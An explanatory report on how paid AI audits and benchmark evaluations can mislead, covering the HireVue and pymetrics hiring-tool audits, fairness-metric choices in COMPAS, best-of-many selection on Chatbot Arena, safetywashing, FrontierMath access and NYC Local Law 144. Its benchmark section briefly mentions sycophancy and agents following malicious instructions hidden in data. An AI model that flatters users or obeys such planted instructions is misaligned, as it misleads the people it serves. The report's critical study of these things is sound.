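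The audit left out HireVue's custom tests, which predict whatever a client cares about, such as sales. ORCAA warned that the use it had studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. It also accepted HireVue's word on which improvements the company had made. ORCAA gave no figures on whether the models accurately predict the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, writing only "they do". Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that ORCAA relied on documents and did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models.

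HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release on 12 January. ORCAA had written: "The assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." By "the assessments", ORCAA meant the ready-made tests for early-career applicants. HireVue changed this to "[HireVue] assessments", which reads as if ORCAA had judged everything the company sells. Lindsey Zuloaga (2021) inserted the company's name without the brackets in *Industry leadership*, a post on HireVue's blog. HireVue did mention early-career hiring in the press release, but called it "a representative use case" four weeks after ORCAA had warned that it might not be representative.

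Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, told The Markup that HireVue had been open to any audit, but ORCAA had asked to concentrate on a single use. She said the two had picked one that overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates take, and that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access in any way. O'Neil could not comment on the audit, so readers had only the client's account of why the auditor never looked at the code. ORCAA's report partly supports Zuloaga, because ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case that would raise hard questions about fairness. Choosing such a case is a sensible way to find problems, but it makes the result a poor guide to the rest of the business.

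HireVue argued that it had been transparent because it had made the report publicly available. At the time, readers had to sign a legal agreement to open the eight-page document, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told VentureBeat that the company had not mischaracterised the audit and he was proud of the outcome. In April 2022, HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* described the full report as available for download on HireVue's website. But readers still had to sign a nondisclosure agreement, according to *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, published later that year by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank.

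The same press release announced that HireVue and ORCAA would continue to work together. This doesn't show that ORCAA softened anything, and ORCAA was frank about the report's limits. Most of the distortion came afterwards, when HireVue described the report to people who were unlikely to read it. HireVue also bought a second audit from an academic who studies employee selection. Landers (2021) compared HireVue's tests with best practice in organisational psychology, which ORCAA had barely covered.

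### Pymetrics and Northeastern University

Pymetrics, a New York start-up, had a similar product and made a more specific promise. A client's best employees played twelve games, and the software learned what distinguished them from other players and looked for the same traits in applicants. Pymetrics then tested each model on a separate group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had stated their sex and ethnicity. The company promised to release a model only if the impact ratio was at least 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use as a rough test for discrimination in hiring.

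In 2020 the company hired computer scientists at Northeastern University to check this promise. The researchers published the results the following year in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), with four pymetrics employees as co-authors. The paper states that the company did not alter the methods or results, and the researchers wrote a separate final report by themselves.

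The terms are public, which is rare. Under Northeastern University's *University-Industry Sponsored Research Agreement*, pymetrics paid $104,465 in three instalments. The money went to the university as a grant, which put an institution between the company and the researchers. In their final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues call the payments "up-front". This slightly overstates the terms, because the last third was due within 30 days of the end of the research. The researchers had 60 days to deliver the report. They say they were paid before delivering it, but the contract didn't guarantee this.

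Pymetrics could see any publication 30 days in advance, ask the researchers to remove trade secrets, and have its repairs described alongside any bad finding. It could not edit or suppress the text. Unless one side broke the contract, either could cancel only with 90 days' notice, so after early May pymetrics could not have stopped the work before its planned end in July. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has published the contract, the budget and the final report, with one section removed at the company's request. He also had to promise not to work for any competitor of pymetrics, which protected the company's secrets, but the contract does not bar him from later working for pymetrics itself.

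The researchers obtained source code, internal manuals, and the files that pymetrics staff had used to build seven models for clients. They kept their tests secret and asked staff only general questions, but the contract had already described one test. In it, the researchers would train a model on a group made up entirely or almost entirely of white men, for example.

They asked five questions.

1. *Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?* It did, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups.
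2. *Do the models use sex or ethnicity to score people?* They did not. Pymetrics used this information only to test the finished models.
3. *Could a client's bad data produce a biased model that passes the test?* The researchers tried to make this happen and failed. The software either corrected the bias or refused to approve the model.
4. *Could an employee release a biased model, by accident or on purpose?* The software did not prevent it. A data scientist could skip the test and upload the model anyway. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers thought gave reasonable protection.
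5. *Could the way pymetrics prepares its data mislead the test?* When players skip part of a game, the software fills the gap with the median value for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, and groups also tended to play differently, so the median might misrepresent them. The researchers filled the gaps by several other methods, and the model they examined still passed.

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, which had a long list of exclusions. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or examine combined groups such as Black women. Pymetrics had shown interest in combined groups, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators don't recognise could have led to legal disputes. The researchers also didn't examine whether pymetrics' games predict job performance, or the company's later checks on real applicants.

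The audit's most serious omission is whether the games predict job performance. A lottery would satisfy the four-fifths rule, so passing it is no evidence that the games identify good employees. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2021), in *A Silicon Valley Love Triangle*, propose audits that identify the assumptions used to justify a hiring tool, such as the idea that a game can reveal a person's suitability for a job. Wilson and colleagues replied in effect that computer scientists aren't qualified to judge this, and they urged pymetrics to publish its own studies of the games. That is a fair reason for those researchers not to address the question, but it doesn't help an applicant whom the games reject, and a company could avoid the question by choosing auditors from a discipline that doesn't ask it.

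The researchers also assumed good faith. Pymetrics drew the random sample of client files itself, though the researchers later watched an employee build a model and saw that the process matched. Brookings recommends that auditors generally not assume good faith and look for signs of manipulation, but it still rates this audit as much more thorough than HireVue's. It considers it relevant that academics with other sources of income audited pymetrics, while a firm that depends on fees audited HireVue. Two cases can't establish that money made the difference, especially since pymetrics had made a precise, documented promise that an auditor could check against its code.

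### When does leniency pay?

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is considering leaving it out of the report. A simple model compares what the auditor would gain with what it risks. Leniency pays when

q × V > p × L

where q is the chance that an adverse report loses the client, V is the value of the client's future business, p is the chance that someone catches the false report, and L is the penalty if they do. The figures below are invented for illustration.

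| Case | Expected gain from leniency (q × V) | Expected penalty (p × L) | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: q = 0.5, V = $200,000, p = 0.05, L = $1 million | $100,000 | $50,000 | Leniency, by $50,000 |
| q falls to 0.1 | $20,000 | $50,000 | Honesty, by $30,000 |
| V falls to $50,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | Honesty, by $25,000 |
| p rises to 0.2 | $100,000 | $200,000 | Honesty, by $100,000 |
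| L rises to $3 million | $100,000 | $150,000 | Honesty, by $50,000 |

At the starting values, a million-dollar penalty doesn't deter the auditor, who is so unlikely to have to pay it. Any one of four changes would reach the break-even point: lowering q to 0.25, lowering V to $100,000, raising p to 0.1, or raising L to $2 million. Having somebody other than the client choose the auditor would lower q, a rule against repeat contracts would lower V, repeat inspections would raise p, and legal liability would raise L.

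A large penalty may not help much if the auditing firm can't pay it. A firm that has only $300,000 and can go bankrupt can't lose more than that, so the expected penalty in the first row drops from $50,000 to $15,000. V may also be too low, since other potential clients will hear that the auditor is strict.

In practice p and L both seem small for AI audits. Brookings compares them with financial audits, where an accounting firm suffers publicly if a client it has approved collapses, as Ernst & Young did over the German payments company Wirecard. A biased hiring tool doesn't make a company collapse. It harms rejected applicants, who rarely learn why they were rejected, and proving discrimination would often require hiring data on many other candidates. Even if an applicant won in court, the auditor would share the liability only if its contract said so. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of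 Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns, however, that auditors could face liability for false assurance because they have no standard practice to point to in their defence.

The model leaves out conscience, and most auditors probably don't calculate like this. But if clients tend to return to auditors who happen to be lenient, lenient firms will grow and strict ones will struggle, even if every auditor is sincere. Brookings similarly concludes that the need to sell services will ultimately decide which auditors survive.

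A more practical weakness is that the model covers only false reports. An auditor who agrees to answer a narrow question can please the client without writing anything untrue. Heavier penalties for false reports might even encourage this. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by the American government agency NTIA, cites a commenter who thought that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question. Such questions are safer for auditors, but it is much easier to give a definite yes or no to "Is the impact ratio above 0.8?" than to "Should an employer use this tool?"

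### Audit washing and competition between auditors

The German Marshall Fund argues that a bad audit can be worse than none, because it can excuse the harm it was supposed to reduce. It recommends that any law or policy on audits specify who audits, what they examine, why, and by what standard. One of its examples of audit washing is HireVue, which advertised that its product had passed an audit. Critics then questioned the auditor's independence and the audit's scope.

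Another of its examples concerns Google. American regulators often settle privacy cases on the condition that the company obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times during the same period, and some of those rulings suggested that it had broken wiretapping laws. The German Marshall Fund explains that such an assessment measures a company against its own goals, whereas a proper audit applies somebody else's standard. The pymetrics audit falls between the two because it tested the company's own promise, which was based on a rule written by regulators.

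A company that pays for an audit doesn't always get a favorable one. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. In their final report, in 2020, they described some of the company's decisions about Donald Trump's posts as "significant setbacks for civil rights". This is consistent with the simple model, because Murphy's reputation depended on civil rights groups that had demanded the audit and would read it closely, so a soft report would probably have done it serious harm. But Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company would not make every change the auditors called for. The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors were independent but still regards the case as a warning, because nothing obliged Facebook to act.

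Few auditors have that kind of audience, and many observers worry that they will compete by being lenient. Chowdhury told VentureBeat that auditing start-ups under pressure to raise revenue might endorse weak audits, and she feared a slide to "the lowest denominator". *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) describes the same danger among the organisations that train and certify auditors. Two associations have started certificate programmes. If more follow, they may compete to offer a cheaper and quicker qualification, and a client could then choose a lenient auditor who holds a genuine certificate.

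Competition also affects what counts as an audit. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that an algorithm audit was whatever the chosen auditor offered. Mona Sloane, quoted in NYU Tandon's *Workplace AI vendors, employers rush to set bias auditing bar*, described a race to set the standard by doing audits before any government agency had defined one. The firms that sell the most audits would then have the most influence on the definition.

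These are mostly predictions. None of these observers measured whether lenient AI auditors win more business, though researchers have run an experiment on paid pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Established auditors also have a commercial interest in warning about cheap rivals. Competition could improve audits if clients valued strictness, and some might. In HR Brew's *Eliminating bias from automated recruiting is easier said than done* (2022), Frida Polli, the chief executive of pymetrics, and Parker of HireVue both said that their audits had helped to build trust. But an employer can get much of that benefit from a lenient audit too, unless its customers can tell the difference. Shareholders who rely on false accounts lose their own money, so they have a reason to learn which auditors are good, whereas an employer who relies on a weak bias audit may never notice that it was weak.

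### Would anyone else pay?

Defenders of paid audits can point to faults that the audits uncovered. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a human reviewer because they contained too little speech to score. An analysis prompted by the audit found a difference that HireVue had apparently missed. The share of videos set aside varied by ethnic group, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". According to ORCAA, HireVue changed the software to score short answers automatically, and the gap closed. It is less clear whether the candidates benefited, because equal rates of human review don't show whether the algorithm judges a short answer more fairly than a person would.

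Without an audit, the public may learn nothing. Brookings gives the example of Amazon, which discovered that its résumé-analysis tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down. Amazon told nobody, and the public found out a few years later from a Reuters reporter. No law required HireVue to hire ORCAA, and critics who treat every voluntary audit as a publicity stunt give the next company another reason to follow its lawyers' advice not to commission one.

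Wilson and colleagues considered doing the audit unpaid but decided against it. They argued that if people trusted only unpaid audits, only those who could afford to work for free would do them, and much of the labour would fall on graduate students. A government or foundation grant would have eased the dilemma, but such grants were scarce. Researchers can also test a product without the company's permission, as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji did with Amazon's face recognition, but they can't see the source code and may break computer access laws.

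Governments sometimes pay for audits. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only three of the nine algorithms it examined at Dutch public bodies met its standards, according to the German Marshall Fund. The auditors deliberately looked for high-risk systems, so the failure rate doesn't prove that they were stricter than a commercial firm would have been. They were also examining the state's own systems, where private companies' trade secrets were less of an obstacle.

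The argument that nobody else would pay for audits is a reason to let companies buy them, at least until there is another source of money, such as a fund that many companies pay into. It doesn't justify the terms on which HireVue released its report. Pymetrics also paid for its audit, but its contract let the researchers publish whatever they found.

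## How can an evaluation mislead when every number in it is true?

A correct figure can still mislead, even when a contract like the one pymetrics signed stops a company from editing its auditor's findings. Someone has to decide which data to combine, which fairness measure to use, which test to run and which attempts to report. Each decision can favour the auditee without making any number false. Readers can often notice this if they know which other figures to ask for.

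### Adding unlike jobs together

New York City's audit rules require employers to publish impact ratios for automated hiring tools. A ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, is only a reason to investigate. An employer may have a good explanation for a low ratio, and a high ratio doesn't prove that the tool is fair.

Suppose an employer uses one tool to select applicants for two jobs.

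| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 42 of 70 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Job B | 10 of 50 (20%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 50 of 100 (50%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.90 |

The tool's ratio is below 0.8 for each job, but it passes comfortably when the auditor pools the jobs, because 70% of the women applied for job A, where the tool selects most applicants, while the men split evenly. The pooled ratio therefore reflects both how the tool treats women and which jobs they applied for. If the women had also split evenly, the tool would have selected 60% of those who applied for job A and 10% of the rest, or 35% overall, and the pooled ratio would have been 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

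If the split had been more lopsided, with 90 of the 100 women applying for job A, the tool would have selected 55 women and 50 men. It would have seemed to favour women while treating them worse in both jobs. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Auditors have a legitimate reason to pool jobs, because small numbers are unreliable. If the tool had selected three more women for job B, that job's ratio would have been 1.0. The gap in job A is harder to attribute to chance, since a tool that treated the sexes equally would produce a gap that large only 2 or 3% of the time. But an employer with 200 job titles would find some ratios below 0.8 by chance.

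A reader should therefore ask for the number of applicants and the number selected, by sex and by job. Anyone can rebuild the table from those counts and see how much each ratio depends on a few people. The same check works when a vendor pools data from several clients.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Even after separating the data properly, evaluators must choose what to measure. COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, and some American courts use the scores to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined scores from Broward County, Florida, and counted 5 or more as high risk. The false positive rate, which is the share of defendants not arrested again who had a high-risk score, was higher for Black defendants than for white defendants.

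COMPAS's makers replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied "roughly the same chance of recidivism, regardless of race" (quoted in *Fairness in machine learning*, 2020).

Both sides' numbers were correct. According to Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, and this difference made the conflict unavoidable. A simplified example with 1,000 defendants in each group shows why. Suppose 60% of the people the tool flags as high risk in each group reoffend, and the tool flags 60% of those who reoffend.

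| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 510 | 390 |
| Flagged, and reoffended | 306 | 234 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 204 | 156 |
| All who did not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 204 / 490 = 42% | 156 / 610 = 26% |

The general relationship is

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

where p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If v and m are the same for both groups but p is not, the false positive rates have to differ. The only escape is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly.

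A vendor can therefore meet one standard, cite it truthfully and leave out the other. The omitted measure is not always the better one. In one example, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) equalised false positive rates by making the risk scores of Black defendants barely better than random. The Black defendants whom a court then detained would not have been the riskiest, but "simply unlucky". The paper also shows that calibrated scores can discriminate. A lender could score applicants by the average default rate in their neighbourhood and ignore their own finances. The scores might be well calibrated, but the lender would still turn away reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods.

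*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) adjusted the COMPAS scores so that they stayed calibrated while a separate label of "high" or "low" risk had equal error rates for both races. But Chouldechova's formula implies that "high risk" would then mean a different chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, so a judge who saw only the label would still be using an unequal measure.

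Asking for both error rates and the calibration figures for each group shows what a vendor has left out. It also helps to ask what the records count as reoffending. Arrest records miss crimes that the police never discover, so if the police watch one group more closely, that distorts every measure in the dispute.

### Fairness hacking

In *Fairness Hacking*, Meding and Hagendorff (2023) describe how someone could exploit this variety on purpose. The name comes from p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. In fairness hacking, the analyst either keeps the same measure and adds or drops groupings, such as age or sex, or keeps the grouping and searches for a measure that gives the desired answer.

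One simulation gave each of 100 imaginary people 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. The simulated algorithm was equally accurate for everyone, but for some attributes, its measured accuracy differed by chance between people who had the attribute and people who didn't. A critic could allege bias by reporting one of those attributes, and a company could deny it by reporting one of the many that showed no gap.

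Meding and Hagendorff trained a model on an American survey of medical care to predict how much care patients would use. They checked it for racial bias with 12 measures. Four indicated bias against white people, and eight indicated bias against Black people.

Another test used invented data with a built-in bias, a difference of 70 percentage points in accuracy between two groups. Three measures failed to detect it, including statistical parity, which compares how often each group receives a given outcome. The impact ratio makes the same comparison, so it would have missed the bias too. For example, a hiring tool can select equal shares of women and men while selecting the men accurately and the women almost at random.

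These experiments show that fairness hacking is possible, but they don't measure how common it is. Meding and Hagendorff call the COMPAS dispute arguably its most famous case, but add that they can't claim either side did it intentionally. That makes the dispute an odd example of what they call a malicious practice in their subtitle. Intent can't be inferred from the published defence, because an honest analyst who prefers calibration would have made the same one.

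One recommendation is to report confidence intervals, which show how far a result could be from the truth by chance, and to apply a stricter standard when an analyst checks many groups. In the medical data, one measure showed a racial gap of 12.1 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 23.8. The interval excludes zero, so the gap looks real. After a correction for the 134 attributes tested, the interval included zero, meaning the gap could be due to chance. The correction makes sense if the analyst was looking for any gap at all, but it is too strict if the law had singled out race from the start, because the other 133 attributes are then irrelevant. A reader therefore needs to know which comparisons the analyst had planned before seeing the data.

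### Publishing the best of many attempts

Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions of a model. Their scores will still differ, because every test involves some luck in the choice of questions or judges. If the luck follows a bell curve, a single score has a 93.3% chance of landing less than 1.5 standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) above the true value. The chance that all ten scores do so is 0.933 to the power of ten, or about 0.50. So about half the time, the highest score will overstate the model's quality by more than 1.5 standard deviations. On average, the highest score is too high by 1.54 standard deviations with ten versions, 0.56 with two, and about 2.0 with 27.

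In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. The researchers combined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies tested several private versions at once and published only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories tested none.

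In a small experiment, they also submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the operator. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they had become suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few contests.

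The operator, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. It also pointed out that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error.

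That last reply is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A 17-point gap between identical models is ordinary noise, and a company that is allowed to discard its lower score benefits from that noise.

LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new visitors voted. Even 11 points could move a model up a place or two where scores are as close together as they were around the identical copies.

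If one of the 27 versions is truly better, choosing it helps users as well as the company, as LMArena argued. But the leaderboard measures only how well a version wins votes on this site. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on data from the leaderboard, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that the related test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it can't show what would happen with human voters.

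Outsiders rarely learn how many versions a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many hidden attempts it would take before luck could explain a published lead. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, because near-copies tend to make the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by luck. In the paper's illustrations, 27 related versions inflated the top score about as much as 5 to 19 unrelated ones would.

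They then examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the company had made only one attempt. So the first thing to check is whether a lead exceeds the margin of error, but evaluations often don't report one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

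### Choosing a test that measures something else

A company can report every attempt, with margins of error, and still mislead if the test doesn't measure what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured safety or just general ability. They combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

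| Safety benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is right or wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ, disambiguated questions | Answering a question about people from different social groups when the text contains the answer | 77% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on a stereotype when the text doesn't contain the answer | −37% |
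| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer that the user prefers | −67% |

For comparison, students' math scores on the two main American college entrance exams correlate at about 82%. A company that builds a larger model will therefore tend to score better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA even if it has done no work on safety. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

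A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more may really mislead people less, and its users benefit whatever the cause. The correlations may also be lower among leading models, since the study compared very small models with ones many times their size, and a wide range of sizes tends to strengthen correlations with capability.

A true score on BBQ, a test for social bias, can mislead if a press release leaves out which half of the test it came from. In one half, the text answers the question. For example, it mentions an old man and a young man and says that the young man couldn't use his phone, and the question is who struggled with the phone. This tests reading comprehension. In the other half, the text doesn't say who struggled, so the answer can expose a stereotype. BBQ's designers included the first half as a contrast to the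 second, but Ren and colleagues found that developers such as Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

The practice has continued with newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. BBQ was often the only bias result companies reported for recent commercial releases. Benchmarks said to measure the same aspect of safety often ranked the models differently, so a company choosing among several would have a good chance of finding one on which its model does well.

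Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same disagreement among three benchmarks for AI agents, which ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Some disagreement was to be expected, because one benchmark tests whether a model recognises danger in a record of an agent's actions, another whether it resists malicious instructions hidden in its data, and the third whether it carries out harmful tasks. None of them alone measures an agent's overall safety.

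R-Judge, the benchmark on recognising danger, had a further problem with its headline score, F1. The score combines the share of dangerous records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are dangerous, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from dangerous ones to some extent. The link with capability also depended on the choice of score. The correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.76 for F1 but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe.

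To interpret a safety score, a reader needs to know what a trivial strategy would score, whether an ordinary capability test would have ranked the models the same way, and how closely the test resembles actual use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed rely on a single exchange with the model, whereas people hold long conversations and agents work through many steps.

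### FrontierMath and access to the questions

A test also loses value if the company can study it beforehand. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. It measures ability rather than safety, but some contributors may have hoped it would give warning of dangerous progress. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released the same day, was the first to thank OpenAI for its support.

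The LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. They had signed confidentiality agreements about the problems, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but admitted that it hadn't done so consistently. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results. The 50 problems whose solutions were hidden from OpenAI weren't ready yet,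 so nobody had used them to check OpenAI's 25% score.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised under the LessWrong post and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Critics there replied that training wasn't the only concern, because a developer could also run many experimental versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever did best. This is again selection from many attempts, but inside the company. OpenAI answered that it had not used the data to guide o3's development at all.

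In April 2025, Epoch AI tested OpenAI's released version of o3, which solved about 10% of the problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the gap between this result and OpenAI's own figure as a reason to examine benchmark claims more closely. But the gap doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing power or tested it on a different selection of problems. In either case, both figures would be true but hard to compare.

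Later results allow a more direct check, because models tuned to the problems a company could see should do worse on the ones it couldn't. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that in the hardest group of problems, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had access to and 10 of the 20 that it did not. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported that the newer GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the accessible problems in the main set, by 52% to 42%, and worse on those in the hardest group, by 25% to 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The samples are small and the accessible problems may be easier or harder than the others, so these results can't rule out a modest advantage from access, but a large one looks unlikely.

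Mistakes in the problems may have distorted the scores more than OpenAI's access did. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the institute corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 because of errors. It also states prominently that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### Deciding before the results are in

Many of these problems arise because somebody chooses after seeing which option looks best, so one remedy is to choose earlier. Meding and Hagendorff recommend preregistration, in which researchers file their plan with a neutral party before they collect data. For a bias audit, the plan could name the groups, the measure, the cut-off score, and how the auditor will combine results from different jobs. The auditor could still report an unexpected finding, but would have to label it as unplanned.

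A preregistered plan needs a date that outsiders can trust. Wang and colleagues wrote down their rules before each stage, but no independent party recorded when they did so, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. They therefore describe all their findings as exploratory. A strong trade-off between two kinds of safety had appeared among their first seven models and vanished when they tested 18, so they had reason to be careful. Preregistration also doesn't fix a poor choice of measure. Pymetrics and its auditors agreed in advance to use the four-fifths rule, but their audit didn't address whether the company's games identify good employees.

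For leaderboards, Singh and colleagues proposed that the operator publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena promised a milder rule. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the winning version's score would be labeled "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after release. New votes are a good way to correct for luck because they test the winner again. But a company that tested exactly ten versions would avoid the label, and new votes don't show whether the company chose a model that suits only this site's visitors.

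Private test sets keep companies from preparing for particular questions, but they also keep critics from checking the questions. FrontierMath's errors show that this problem can be serious. Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's problems as samples, which lets outsiders judge the style but not the accuracy of the rest. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark that avoids this problem. It has 68 mathematical questions that nobody had answered as of August, written in a language that lets a computer check proofs. The questions can be public because there was no answer key to leak.

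A computer can't verify fairness the way it can verify a proof, so an audit of a hiring tool has to rely on secrecy or surprise, as the experiment with fictitious résumés did.

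## Does making audits compulsory end the theatre?

A company that buys its own audits can skip them or withhold unwelcome results. New York City tried to prevent both with Local Law 144, the first law to require outside bias audits of commercial AI systems. The City Council passed it in late 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. It is the best test so far of whether compulsion makes audits more than a formality, and it has worked badly for most of its existence.

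### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

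The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The most important of the detailed rules written by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines that phrase. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors.

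Suppose two retailers rent the same résumé-scoring tool. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and experience and an interview 30% each. The law covers this retailer because the score outweighs each of the other factors. The second gives all three factors equal weight, so it is exempt, even though a low score can still get an applicant rejected. Each retailer decides for itself whether the law covers it and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

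If the law does apply, an auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss large disparities among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, a ratio of 0.33.

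Auditors also have considerable freedom in choosing data. They may pool records from several employers, and DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that those employers needn't have been hiring for the same type of job. Pooling unlike jobs can hide a low ratio in each. An employer already using the tool can rely on pooled records only if it contributed some of its own. The department set no standard for statistical significance or for the artificial test data that auditors may use when real records are scarce. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

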